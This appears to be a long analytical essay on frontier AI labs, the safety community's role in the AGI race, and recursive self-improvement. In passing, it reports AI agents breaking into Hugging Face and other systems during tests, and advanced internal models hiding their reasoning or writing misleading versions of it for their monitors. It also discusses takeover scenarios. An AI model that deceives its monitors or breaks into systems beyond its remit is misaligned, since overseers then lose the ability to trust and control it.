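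The difference between academics and lab staff is the most useful result here, because both groups know how the technology works. But only 25 of the 182 people Field and colleagues invited took part. They found seven of the 25 by searching for papers on topics such as recursive self-improvement (RSI), and ten through personal recommendations and contacts from a training programme for AI safety researchers. People who agree to discuss RSI for 40 to 60 minutes are likely to find it important.

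A much larger survey found that these worries are unusual among AI researchers in general. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes how a University College London team asked more than 4,000 researchers in over 90 countries what worried them most about AI. Only about 3% mentioned human extinction or something similar, and another 4% mentioned keeping AI aligned and under control. Malicious use, ordinary misuse and misinformation each came up two or three times as often as extinction. The share worried about extinction was about the same in industry as in universities.

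The two results don't conflict as much as they seem to. The London team asked people an open question about their single greatest worry, whereas Field and colleagues had told people that the subject was automated AI research. The London team's respondents also answered before the summer of 2026, when models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into real computer systems. The larger survey does show that working in the AI industry is not enough to make someone preoccupied with extinction, so the preoccupation at the frontier labs comes from something more specific to those labs or the people who join them.

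### Mathematics, medicine and products

The companies do much besides trying to automate their own research. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped produce proofs for hundreds of other problems. The job titles on *Pacing the Frontier* show some of their other work. OpenAI's signatories include a labour economist, several people who work on robotics, and someone whose title is "AGI Benefits / Health AI". Anthropic's include its head of sales to small businesses ("Head of SMB") and an account executive for the public sector. Google's include a researcher on AI and society.

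The list suggests that these companies do more than one thing, though several of these activities also serve RSI. Field and colleagues found that 17 of their 25 interviewees expected AI to progress gradually from helping with programming to doing science alone. One researcher at a frontier company thought that a model that is very good at coding is "almost already very good" at machine-learning research. On that view, a coding assistant is both a product and a step towards an automated researcher. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called automating scientific discovery a main priority and described a plan to build automated researchers that improve AI further. Mathematics fits easily into that plan. When OpenAI briefed reporters on a mathematical breakthrough in September, it also told them that it had begun training a significantly more powerful model on 28 August.

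Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic's staff were making heavy use of an unreleased model for coding, agentic work and generating data, and that the company had no plans to offer it to customers. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that the company's engineers produced eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had earlier, but warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. OpenAI hired Lilian Weng, a co-founder of its rival Thinking Machines, to lead its work on recursive self-improvement (RSI). Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) cited her move as one sign that labs and investors were organising around the possibility of RSI.

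A reasonable test of breadth is whether a company would keep a project that contributed nothing to AI research. Coding tools and mathematics might not pass in their present form. Health research, economic research and sales to small businesses probably would. If sales counted as a means to RSI because they pay for training runs, as a critic could argue, so would everything else a company does to earn money, and no list of projects could show breadth.

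A better objection is that people can work on a wide range of subjects and still all assume the same future. The job title "AGI Benefits / Health AI", for example, presents medicine as something that AGI will be good for. An economist who studies which jobs AI will replace may likewise take the arrival of AGI as given and work out the consequences. Altman gave a similar account of his own motives in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, a conversation about building a consumer technology company. Asked why he had started OpenAI, he began with his long-standing belief in what would follow from building AGI.

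Ngo's claim was about strategy, and a list of the labs' projects provides little evidence about that. The labs' other work does count against a cruder version of his claim, that everyone there works only on recursive self-improvement (RSI).

### Other reasons for a narrow strategy

Competition could produce much of what Ngo describes without the safety community's influence. Early in 2026 Anthropic refused a request from the US Defense Department on safety grounds. The department cut its use of Claude and labelled the company a supply chain risk, and within hours OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for classified networks. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) used the case to show that when one company refuses, another is likely to step in. A company in Anthropic's position would have a reason to try to stay ahead whatever it made, even if its staff had no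 theory about AGI.

Pressure from investors may make the labs' focus broader than their researchers would like, since customers pay for useful products. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models* pointed out that within two weeks both companies had published warnings about frontier AI, released their most powerful models yet, and filed to sell shares to the public. One startup founder told Field and colleagues that many researchers "live in this world where their main concern is super intelligence", while their companies need to raise another $20 billion every year and show growing revenue.

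But the profit motive can also favour RSI. A former frontier-lab researcher told Field and colleagues that $100,000 of computing might do AI research that would otherwise cost $1 million in salaries. If that is roughly right, a company that cared only about profit would use its best models for its own research before selling them. Ten of the 25 interviewees mentioned this trade-off between using scarce computing power for research and using it to serve customers, and twelve thought companies would hold models back to avoid helping competitors.

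Success with one method has a similar effect. Daniel Filan reminded McLean that many people once expected the first generally intelligent system to resemble AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at Go, because it was the exciting breakthrough at the time. Later they expected it to be a language model. Ngo remembers a DeepMind that pursued several approaches at once. A company may drop the others simply because one started to work, and its staff will then seem to think more narrowly than before, whatever they believe about their moral duties.

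Hiring matters too. Coxon chose Anthropic because he already cared about safety, so his concern about AI is little evidence of how the company changed him. Marks' observation that senior employees worry more is just as ambiguous. People may grow more worried the longer they stay, the early employees who are now senior may have joined because they were worried, or senior staff may see results that junior staff don't.

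That leaves the possibility that lab staff focus on RSI because the evidence points that way. Some have clearly responded to events. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. According to a source in Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), this set off a broader shift in thinking at the labs about how to build larger models safely. Mills' sources are afraid because, they say, the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write out a misleading version of it for the people who monitor them. These observations of particular models could alarm someone who had never read LessWrong.

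They also all came after Ngo's post. His description may have been more accurate in June than it was by the end of the year, after the break-ins, the letter and the pauses in training. But a belief that shuts off people's imagination would probably not leave them this ready to change their plans. The events seem to have made many employees doubt that anyone can control RSI, which is quite different from being convinced that they must be the ones to control it.

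This evidence supports a modest version of the claim. Lab staff, especially at Anthropic, think about RSI far more than most AI researchers do, and most of the strategies they debate concern it, but they can probably think about other things. There is little evidence on whether the safety community's moral test made them this way, because nobody measured what they thought before they joined.

### How to separate influence from selection

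A study could settle a good part of this if a lab cooperated. Researchers would ask everyone who applies for a job to describe, in terms that supporters would recognise, as many strategies for dealing with advanced AI as they can. The researchers would then follow two groups, the people whom the lab only just hired and those whom it only just turned down. These should be much alike when they apply, so a difference that appears later is probably due to working at the lab. AI researchers who never applied would provide a baseline. Suppose that the average counts came out like this (the numbers are invented):

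| Group | Strategies described at the start | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers who did not apply | 8 | 7 |
| Applicants whom the lab narrowly turned down | 6 | 5 |
| Applicants whom the lab narrowly hired | 6 | 3 |

Applicants start with two fewer strategies than other researchers, a difference due to selection. Everyone loses at least one strategy over the year, perhaps because of the news. The applicants the lab hired lose three, so working there accounts for the other two. If the applicants it hired and those it didn't had both ended the year with five strategies, the lab would have hired narrow thinkers without making anyone narrower.

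The loss of those two strategies would still have more than one possible cause, since new employees meet believers and see unreleased models at the same time. To separate these causes, the researchers could compare teams that have access to the strongest models with teams that don't. They could also show the same internal results to outside experts who have no ties to the company. If the outsiders drop the same strategies, the evidence explains the change. If only employees drop them, Ngo's explanation becomes more plausible, though ordinary loyalty to an employer might have the same effect. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) used a simpler, related method with 111 AI experts, who reported how familiar they were with safety research and how exposure to different safety arguments shifted their views.

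The study would also have to track people who leave. If 30 of a lab's 100 employees want to stop training new models and 20 of those 30 resign, the share who want to stop falls from 30% to 12.5%. The lab then looks much more uniform, although nobody has changed their mind. Coxon urged other lab researchers to consider leaving, as he had. The more of them who do, the more closely the remaining staff will fit Ngo's description.

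## Did the safety community speed up the race to AGI?

In his June post, Ngo also blames the safety community for the pace of AI development. He writes that Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Sundar Pichai of Google took AGI seriously only because OpenAI forced them to, and that a race among their three companies alone would have been far calmer. If he is right, people who feared AGI helped bring it closer, because their ideas, money and introductions helped the companies that started the race.

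Court documents now make it possible to check much of this. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, sued the company, Altman and Microsoft over OpenAI's turn from charity to business, and the case went to trial in Oakland in the spring of 2026. GeekWire went through more than 200 of the documents and warned that they were a partial record, selected by Musk's side to support its claims. The witnesses also had billions of dollars at stake. Emails from 2015 to 2019 are better evidence than testimony, since their writers didn't know how things would turn out.

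### DeepMind's first investors

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010 to build AGI. Few investors would have listened to them then, but Peter Thiel did. Thiel funded the Singularity Summit, an annual AI conference that Yudkowsky hosted, and Hassabis met him there and won his backing, according to LittleSis, a database of ties between powerful people. Business Insider reports that Hassabis had prepared for a year and, at a party at Thiel's house, talked about chess, which he knew Thiel loved. Thiel met all three founders the next day and later invested about $2.25 million.

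Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a major donor to AI safety work, invested through his fund, which joined DeepMind's second and third funding rounds and ended up with about 1% of the company. In a comment on *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, he corrected the impression that he had invested from the start.

These sums are tiny by later standards, but they came when almost nobody else was offering money. Altman told Bloomberg that it was "impossible to overstate how nonmainstream AGI was in 2014", and that people were afraid to talk to him because he wanted to start an AGI project (repeated in Fortune, 2025). At that time, an introduction could matter as much as a large sum of money.

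Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, in what Edge describes as its largest European acquisition up to then. Musk may have helped cause the sale. According to *Book review*, a LessWrong review of Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, Musk had bragged to Larry Page, Google's co-founder, about his own investment in the company. Musk then tried to buy DeepMind himself. Hassabis chose Google mainly because it could credibly promise enough computing power.

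Hassabis hoped to manage the dangers by gathering the best AI developers into one team, a plan that people sometimes compared to the Manhattan Project. If it had worked, the safety community's early help might have produced a single careful project instead of a race. It failed because others who shared his fears did not trust him or DeepMind's new owner. The same *Book review* quotes Mallaby's account of a DeepMind safety board meeting at SpaceX. Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman, who both later funded OpenAI, attended as invited guests.

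### OpenAI and the fear of Google

On 25 May 2015 Altman told Musk in an email that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". He wrote that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". The email is in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation on LessWrong.

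It is the best evidence for Ngo's account of how people come to want control. Altman worries about AI, considers stopping it, gives up on that in one line, and proposes to build it. A commenter on the archive adds that Altman and Musk had both read *Superintelligence*, philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book on how AI could escape human control, and had both met Bostrom in 2015. So the community's ideas had certainly reached them.

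But they feared a rival most. Musk told the jury that Google had had all the money, computers and talent for AI, and that "there was no counterbalance" (The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026)). In February 2016 he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", and that a DeepMind victory would be very bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

Within two years, the other founders had the same fear about Musk. OpenAI wanted to set up a for-profit company, and Musk insisted on initial control and more than half of the shares. In September 2017, co-founders Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman wrote to him that OpenAI existed to avoid an "AGI dictatorship". They agreed with him that Hassabis might create one, but said the structure Musk wanted would let him become a dictator too. In May 2026, Altman similarly testified to the jury that the founders thought no single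 person should control AGI (OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026)). Altman compared the wish to control AGI to the ring of power more than eight years after the quarrel.

The emails also support Ngo's idea that a sense of goodness draws people in. When DeepMind prepared counteroffers to OpenAI's first recruits in December 2015, Altman reported that the team felt great, because DeepMind didn't have "do the right thing" on its side. In a later list of what rivals paid, Brockman wrote that Facebook had verbally offered one of the founding researchers about $1.25 million a year. OpenAI was paying its founding team $275,000 plus some stock. In 2018 Brockman called the moral high ground "our biggest tool". A company has an advantage in a race if it can hire people for much less than rivals would pay because they believe in its mission.

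But some safety advocates argued against this. In January 2016 someone whose name the court redacted warned Musk that giving AI away might make the world less safe, and pointed him to an essay on Slate Star Codex, a blog that many LessWrong readers follow. Sutskever answered that OpenAI would become less open as AI got closer and that sharing everything was useful for recruitment in the meantime, to which Musk replied only "Yup".

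Holden Karnofsky ran Open Philanthropy, the largest funder in effective altruism, which granted OpenAI $30 million in 2017. That September, Shivon Zilis, an adviser to OpenAI, wrote in notes to Musk that the plan for a for-profit company annoyed Karnofsky, and that he might give more if OpenAI stayed a charity. Altman mentioned $100 million. So the community helped fund OpenAI, but one of its most powerful members also tried to keep the company away from investors.

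Even $100 million would not have been enough for OpenAI for long. Sutskever testified that after OpenAI's program beat an elite player of the video game *Dota 2* in August 2017, the founders realised they would "need a big computer" (Piedmont Exedra (2026)). A month earlier, he had told Musk that OpenAI should increase its number of GPUs, the chips used to train AI, from 600 to 5,000 as soon as possible, and that less than $10 billion of hardware could ultimately produce AGI. By the end of 2018 Musk, who had left the board, thought OpenAI needed billions of dollars a year immediately.

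In January 2018, Andrej Karpathy, who had moved from OpenAI to Tesla, wrote that if OpenAI couldn't seriously compete with Google but kept publishing its research, it "might in fact be making things worse", because Google could copy any advance and apply it at a much larger scale. Karpathy wanted to win the race, but his warning was an early version of Ngo's complaint.

In a charter published that April, OpenAI expressed concern about a "competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions" and promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first. But it also stated as a principle that it had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", because policy work and safety advocacy alone would not be enough.

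### Why Microsoft paid

Donors could never have bought the computers that OpenAI wanted. Microsoft could, so Ngo's history depends a great deal on why it agreed.

Microsoft began in 2016 by selling OpenAI $60 million of computing for $10 million. In August 2017 Altman asked Nadella for roughly another $300 million worth, most of which OpenAI couldn't pay for. Sherwood News' *Emails show Microsoft wasn’t impressed by OpenAI’s early work* (2026) reproduces parts of the discussion that followed. Nadella wrote that he couldn't tell what research OpenAI was doing, and that he had heard Musk was telling everyone it was on the verge of "some big AGI breakthroughs". Harry Shum, who led Microsoft's AI research, had visited OpenAI a year earlier and seen no sign of a coming breakthrough. Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, was "highly skeptical" (PC Gamer).

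Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientist, had offered Brockman a joint project on using AI to extend human intellect rather than to beat humans, but sensed little interest. The strongest argument for granting Altman's request was that OpenAI might otherwise go to Amazon and badmouth Microsoft as it left, but Microsoft turned him down.

By June 2019 Scott had changed his mind, for reasons that had little to do with AGI. Nadella and Scott (2019) discussed them in *Thoughts on OpenAI*, an email exchange now public with large parts blacked out. Google had built a language model called BERT, and Microsoft needed about six months to train its own copy of the large version, which had 340 million parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). By then Google had had a year to put BERT into its products and move on to bigger models. One measure of how well Google Search answered questions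 had jumped by 10 percentage points, and Gmail's auto-complete was "getting scarily good". Scott was "very, very worried". Nadella forwarded the message to the finance chief, Amy Hood, as a good explanation of why he wanted the OpenAI deal.

AGI is not mentioned in the legible parts. Scott and Hood made much the same case to Microsoft's board that month, in a memo that GeekWire described when Scott testified. They argued that Google had pulled ahead and that building a rival programme alone would be "time-consuming and risky". The board approved $1 billion. Within six months, Microsoft and OpenAI had built the supercomputer on which OpenAI trained GPT-3.

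This reverses part of Ngo's account. Microsoft invested in OpenAI because it was worried about Google. BERT came from Google's own researchers rather than from DeepMind, and Scott had been "highly dismissive" of DeepMind's victories at games.

The email still gives Ngo's argument some support. Scott was impressed by "the scale of their ambition" at OpenAI, DeepMind and Google Brain, and people who believed in AGI had founded OpenAI and DeepMind. Microsoft's own deep-learning teams were very small, and their ambitions "constrained". Bill Gates wanted Microsoft to do the work itself. Without OpenAI, the company would probably have followed his advice and taken longer.

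Microsoft's early agreements with OpenAI gave it no share in any technology that OpenAI developed after reaching AGI, Piedmont Exedra reported from Nadella's testimony. This suggests that Nadella didn't expect AGI soon, since an investor who did would have fought hard over that clause, though OpenAI may have refused to sign without it. Microsoft obtained rights to that technology in a 2025 restructuring. The change fits Ngo's view that working with OpenAI taught Nadella to take AGI seriously, or at least to see it as worth owning.

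Commercial fear explains the rest of Microsoft's interest in OpenAI. In April 2022 Nadella wrote in an email that Microsoft could become the next IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft (The Next Web's *Nadella feared Microsoft would become ‘the next IBM.’*). Planning documents from early 2023 set a target of a $92 billion return on an investment of about $13 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026). Nadella told the jury that other potential investors had passed on OpenAI in its early years (Quartz (2026)), so Microsoft was not simply the first of many willing investors.

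The money then changed OpenAI, a company that safety fears had helped to create. By 2022, a profit motive determined how fast it moved. Mira Murati, who ran its partnerships, noted that year that the goal staff mentioned most often was $100 million in revenue. Altman had told them that they had to reach it to justify Microsoft's next investment.

### Anthropic splits off

Dario Amodei, who had led research at OpenAI, left at the end of 2020 with a group of colleagues and founded Anthropic the next year. They wanted a company that put safety first. Altman had thought in 2015 that Google shouldn't reach AGI alone, and they thought much the same about OpenAI.

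The safety community's role is clearest in the case of Anthropic. Tallinn led the company's first funding round, of $124 million, and Bankman-Fried's companies provided most of the $580 million it raised in 2022. Many of its early staff came from the same community. Without effective altruism, some of these people might still have left OpenAI and found investors, but it's hard to see who would have invested that much so early, when the company had no product.

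Anthropic didn't start the chatbot race. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research, but didn't release it to the public until 2023, after ChatGPT. It has affected the pace much more since then, because it is one of the few companies that can match OpenAI's best models.

Ngo claims that Altman and Amodei loathe each other. The trial testimony and the emails don't settle whether this is true. OpenAI's charter promised that the company would help a safety-conscious rival that got close to AGI first. If Ngo is right, Altman would find reasons not to help if that rival were Amodei's company.

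### ChatGPT and what followed

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and it reached 100 million users within two months. Two of OpenAI's board members, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had ties to effective altruism. GeekWire reported from their depositions that both learned of the release from screenshots on Twitter, which McCauley called "extremely concerning". They were responsible for guarding OpenAI's mission, but they had no say in the release that did most to speed up the race.

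Altman was already thinking about competitors two months earlier, when he proposed to the board that OpenAI give away a model about as capable as GPT-3. In an email quoted in Willison (2026), he wrote that one advantage was that this "makes it harder for new efforts to get funded". A cynic would call this an attempt to crush rivals, but it could also have meant fewer companies in the race, which is roughly what Ngo wishes had happened.

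Google had built a similar chatbot, LaMDA, by 2021, but had not released it to the public. Its managers now declared a "code red", launched a competitor, Bard, and in April 2023 merged Google Brain with DeepMind. Nadella said in a February 2023 interview that he wanted people to know Microsoft had made Google dance. This is good evidence that OpenAI and Microsoft changed Google's pace, but weaker evidence about Pichai's beliefs, because Google had by then owned DeepMind, a company devoted to AGI, for nine years, and a chatbot that answers questions threatens Google's search advertising business. Fortune described the rivalry at the time as an arms race, and quoted an analyst who thought it was about "capturing the next great pool of wealth in technology".

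Zuckerberg fits Ngo's account better. In 2016 he called Musk's fears of AI "hysterical" and said that machines would remain subservient, not "superhuman", unless people really messed something up. By July 2025 he was saying that superintelligence was "now in sight". *‘It’s missing something’* (2025) lists this remark alongside his rivals' claims. Also in July, he moved Meta's AI work into a new organisation, Meta Superintelligence Labs. The Spectator Australia noted that his announcement closely resembled a blog post Altman had published a few weeks earlier.

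The immediate cause was the disappointing reception of Meta's Llama 4 model that spring. Zuckerberg responded by spending huge sums on researchers, as Stratechery's *Checking In on AI and the Big Five* described. He was trying to catch up in a race that OpenAI had started. That November, Microsoft set up its own superintelligence team under Suleyman, who had co-founded DeepMind 15 years earlier.

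It is hard to tell from outside whether any of these executives believes in superintelligence, though Ngo says they don't. When *WIRED* asked Nadella in June 2023 if he agreed with Altman that superintelligence would happen, he replied that he was "much more focused on the benefits to all of us" (Lovely, in *A Compilation of Tech Executives' Statements on AI Existential Risk*). He seems to have been avoiding the question. Yet Scott, his technology chief, signed a statement the same year that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

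In July 2026 Zuckerberg was still promoting "personal superintelligence", which he wants to make broadly available (Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026)). A product that everyone can have is very different from the one ring. But people who sell AI benefit from calling it superintelligence. Heavy spending doesn't prove that they expect superintelligence either. Microsoft's total spending on OpenAI, which one of its managers put at over $100 billion, would make sense to someone who expected only a very large software business. Ngo's claim about what the three men privately believe is therefore only his opinion.

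### Would the giants have raced anyway?

Google's researchers invented the transformer, the design behind almost all of today's language models, without any help from the safety community, and published it in 2017. Google also had more computers than anyone. In July 2017, Sutskever estimated that Google Brain had around 100,000 GPUs. Meta, whose AI lab opened in 2013, had 15,000 to 20,000, and OpenAI had 600. Karpathy estimated that Google accounted for about a third of all AI research.

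Google was also making its models bigger. The large version of BERT, released in October 2018, had 340 million parameters. A year later Google published T5, whose largest version had 11 billion, about 32 times as many. OpenAI had released the first part of GPT-2 in between, so its example may have helped, but such a large increase in a year suggests that Google didn't need much encouragement.

All the large companies had ordinary reasons to keep improving language models. Better models improved search, email and translation. Microsoft feared Google and Amazon long before it feared OpenAI. That rivalry didn't depend on anyone believing in AGI, and it counts against the idea that the three giants would have moved slowly.

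They might have lacked the willingness to release strange products early. A chatbot that makes things up could have hurt Google's search business, while OpenAI had no comparable business to lose. ChatGPT showed investors and boards of directors all at once how much people wanted a chatbot. Without it, Google could have spent longer using the technology for features like autocomplete in Gmail. This is the most convincing version of Ngo's claim, and it concerns the speed of the commercial boom more than the speed of research.

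A calmer race would not necessarily have been safer. Musk and Altman founded OpenAI because they expected Google to lead the field alone. If they were right, then without OpenAI one company would have held a lead of several years, and no outsider could have judged what it had built. Anyone who shares Ngo's objection to people grasping for the power AGI would bring should also be uneasy about Google keeping that power unchallenged.

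### How many years?

Nobody can measure how much later today's AI would have arrived without the safety community, but a simple calculation shows what the answer depends on. It assumes, as Sutskever told Musk in 2017, that "hardware defines the surface of potential AI breakthroughs". On this view, researchers find the right methods once they have enough computing power, so when AI arrives depends on how fast the biggest training runs grow.

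The numbers here are invented. Suppose that a dollar buys 1.4 times as much computing every year, whatever anyone believes about AGI. Suppose also that from 2020 to 2026 the race made companies triple the budget of their largest training run each year. The computing power in the largest run then grew by a factor of 3 × 1.4 = 4.2 a year for six years. If budgets had instead grown by a factor of *b* each year, reaching the same level would have taken

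6 × ln(4.2) / ln(1.4 × *b*) years

| Yearly growth of the largest budget | Years to reach the 2026 level | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times (the race) | 6.0 | none |
| 2.5 times | 6.9 | 0.9 years |
| 2 times | 8.4 | 2.4 years |
| 1.5 times | 11.6 | 5.6 years |

The length of the delay depends heavily on how much Google, Microsoft and Meta would have spent on their own. Google's jump from BERT to T5 suggests fast growth and a short delay, but Microsoft's refusal in 2017 and the small teams Scott complained about in 2019 suggest slower growth and a longer delay. The delay would exceed five years only if all three companies had been timid with a technology that was already improving their products.

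We can attribute only part of any delay to the safety community. Altman and Musk were ambitious and interested in AI for several reasons, so one of them might have started something like OpenAI without having read Bostrom. If the chance of that was 50%, the expected delay falls from the 2.4 years in the middle of the table to 1.2 years, or about 14 months. A range of a few months to three years seems reasonable.

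The calculation leaves out factors that would lengthen the delay. Without ChatGPT, fewer researchers would have joined the field, and better methods might have come more slowly. The calculation also omits DeepMind. If Thiel had never met Hassabis, many talented people might have spent the 2010s on something else. But the delay would be shorter if another company had released a successful chatbot, since the boom would then have started only a little later.

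The safety community may have affected how many companies are competing to build AGI more than when AGI arrives. OpenAI began as a reaction to DeepMind, and Anthropic as a reaction to OpenAI. Musk started a third such company, xAI, in March 2023, also to build AGI (Fortune (2025)). All three were founded partly out of fear of whoever was already ahead, and each new company made it harder for the others to agree to slow down.

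### Who accepts the blame

In February 2023, Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else. He said Yudkowsky had gotten many people interested in AGI, helped DeepMind find funding, and played a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have been teasing a fierce critic, but his point about DeepMind matches the record, and as a co-founder of OpenAI he was well placed to know what led to its founding.

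Yudkowsky has written that OpenAI's launch "trashed humanity's chances of survival", blaming the people who launched it. Some effective altruists have concluded that, if he is right, the harm from playing even a small part in making AI safety popular outweighs any good their movement has done. Some of McLean's interviewees had criticised the field on similar grounds.

Others in the community think this is entirely wrong. They had expected AGI to come from finance, or from large companies with no interest in the danger, and they see OpenAI and DeepMind taking the lead as a clear improvement. They think the race would have happened anyway, and that the community's achievement was to put people who worried about the danger near the front of it.

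OpenAI's record gives that view little support. Sutskever helped set up a team there to keep extremely powerful AI under control, but the company disbanded it shortly after he left in May 2024. When the board dismissed Altman in November 2023, it used a power the founders had designed for such a situation. Microsoft offered jobs to the entire staff, hundreds of employees threatened to leave, and the board took Altman back after five days. Sutskever, who had voted to remove Altman, testified that he changed sides because he feared the company would be destroyed.

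Anthropic is a better case. It held Claude back in 2022, when it could have released first. In July 2026, within two days of each other, Amodei called for mandatory safety testing and Zuckerberg called for broad access to superintelligence. If every frontier lab had a chief executive like Zuckerberg, there would probably be less pressure within the industry for such tests. This benefit is real, but the race has limited it. By September 2026, staff at the labs were asking outsiders to slow them down, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), and Anthropic was still training larger models.

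## Does the future depend on recursive self-improvement?

Fear that a rival would reach AGI first was a major reason for founding OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. That fear makes most sense if the winner gets to decide nearly everything afterwards. In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good gave the classic argument for expecting this, in a passage that Salvaggio (2026) quotes in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*.

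Good imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones still. Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

The argument gives a reason to expect machines to keep improving without human help, but it doesn't establish how fast or how far. Suppose the first machine designs one that is 10 points better on some scale, the next adds 5 points, the next 2.5, and so on. The machines improve forever, but the total gain never reaches 20 points. Good also started from a machine that already outperforms everyone at everything. The labs' current models do part of the work of AI research, and people now disagree mostly about what happens between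 these models and Good's machine.

Yudkowsky, who popularised the term recursive self-improvement (RSI), described a "seed AI" that would set off an intelligence explosion by improving itself. In the most dramatic version, the seed is a "brain in a box in a basement". *Foom & Doom 1: "Brain in a box in a basement"* defends a "sharp localized takeoff", in which a far more powerful kind of AI that needs much less computing appears suddenly in an unprepared world. The essay's main argument is that intelligence has a fairly simple core that nobody has discovered yet, and it cites the human brain as proof that such a core can exist.

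If that happened, very little outside the basement would matter, because legislators couldn't regulate something they hadn't heard of and rivals would have no time to catch up. The image of the one ring fits this scenario better than any other. But the danger described in the essay would come from a kind of AI that doesn't exist yet, so measurements of today's language models are weak evidence for or against it.

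### Ngo's side of the 2021 debate

Ngo's debate with Yudkowsky in autumn 2021 led him to write up his own view, which Yudkowsky then annotated. Ngo began by noting that people once thought of chess as the pinnacle of human reasoning, yet a program useless for almost anything else mastered it. Much the same happened with Go, StarCraft, Dota and protein folding. He expected this pattern to continue until after AI had surpassed people at proving theorems, programming, many other office jobs and many kinds of science.

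This is why he thinks the future depends on more than one AI improving itself in isolation. He expected a long series of powerful systems with uneven abilities before anything like Good's ultraintelligent machine, and each would change the conditions in which the next one appeared.

Yudkowsky replied that he was "pretty fine with something proving the Riemann Hypothesis before the world ends". He was much less comfortable with an AI that could design molecular machines, since that ability would let it change the world drastically. Claude has since helped to prove the hypothesis, but both men had allowed for that, so the proof doesn't help show which of them is right.

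They also disagreed about how human intelligence differs from that of other apes. Ngo expected Yudkowsky to argue that an AI must go through a sharp change in how it thinks before it can reason about new subjects, as humans supposedly did. Ngo doubted that humans had, because our brains closely resemble those of chimpanzees and evolution had little time to redesign them. He thought chimpanzees had a good deal of general intelligence but no culture in which to build up technology, so nothing trained them to use their intelligence for that. AI learns from human culture from the start, so it can't make the same leap by acquiring culture later. Ngo admitted that the success of language models had moved him towards this view, which weakens it as a prediction.

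Carl Shulman, another participant, described one way large jumps could still happen. Making fewer errors at each step of a long chain of reasoning could have an outsized effect in programming, engineering or strategy. An AI that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 100-step chain only 37% of the time. At 99.9%, it completes the chain 90% of the time, and from outside, that small gain in reliability would look like a new ability.

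Ngo thought most of the danger would come from AI that learns by open-ended trial and error in the world. He expected this to take a long time, because feedback on long projects arrives slowly and rich artificial training environments are hard to make. Yudkowsky thought that setting an AI hard problems would be much easier than making an AI that could solve them, so a shortage of problems wouldn't slow progress much.

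Ngo gave a similar account a few months later, when he told Filan that AGI is a matter of degree. He expected AI to outdo people at tasks lasting five minutes, then an hour, then perhaps a day, well before it could run a six-month project. He was skeptical of the "pivotal act", a single drastic step, such as melting every GPU on Earth, that would end the danger. He expected something more like the world dealing with the problem as people became aware of it.

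Two of his answers in that interview are closer to roon's view than the June post is. He thought the build-up might last no more than a couple of years, which is a short time for governments. Filan also asked whether a developer whose AI could plan a year ahead might matter far more to the world than rivals whose AI could plan a month or two ahead, and Ngo said that seemed right.

### A model of the feedback

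A simple model shows what would have to be true for AI research to speed itself up. Let *R* be all the research that anyone has ever done on AI software, and let *S* be the level of that software. The exponent *r* describes how well research pays:

*S* = *R*ʳ

Doubling the total research multiplies *S* by 2.8 if *r* is 1.5, but by only 1.6 if *r* is 0.7. Now suppose AI does all the research, at a rate proportional to *S*.

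To double *S*, the total research has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*). With *r* = 1.5 that factor is 1.59, so each doubling takes 1.59 times as much new research as the one before. But the AI now works twice as fast, so the doubling takes 1.59 ÷ 2 = 0.79 times as long. With *r* = 0.7 the factor is 2.69, and each doubling takes 1.35 times as long as the last. In general each one takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long. If the first doubling takes a year, the next four go like this:

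| Doubling of *S* | *r* = 1.5 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 9.5 | 12 | 16 |
| Third | 7.6 | 12 | 22 |
| Fourth | 6.0 | 12 | 29 |
| Fifth | 4.8 | 12 | 39 |
| All five | 40 | 60 | 119 |

In the right-hand column, AI builds AI with no human help and progress still slows down, so fully automating AI research is not enough for an intelligence explosion. In the left-hand column, the doublings get shorter so quickly that infinitely many would fit into less than five years. That can't happen, so something the model leaves out would have to stop it, but a great deal could change first.

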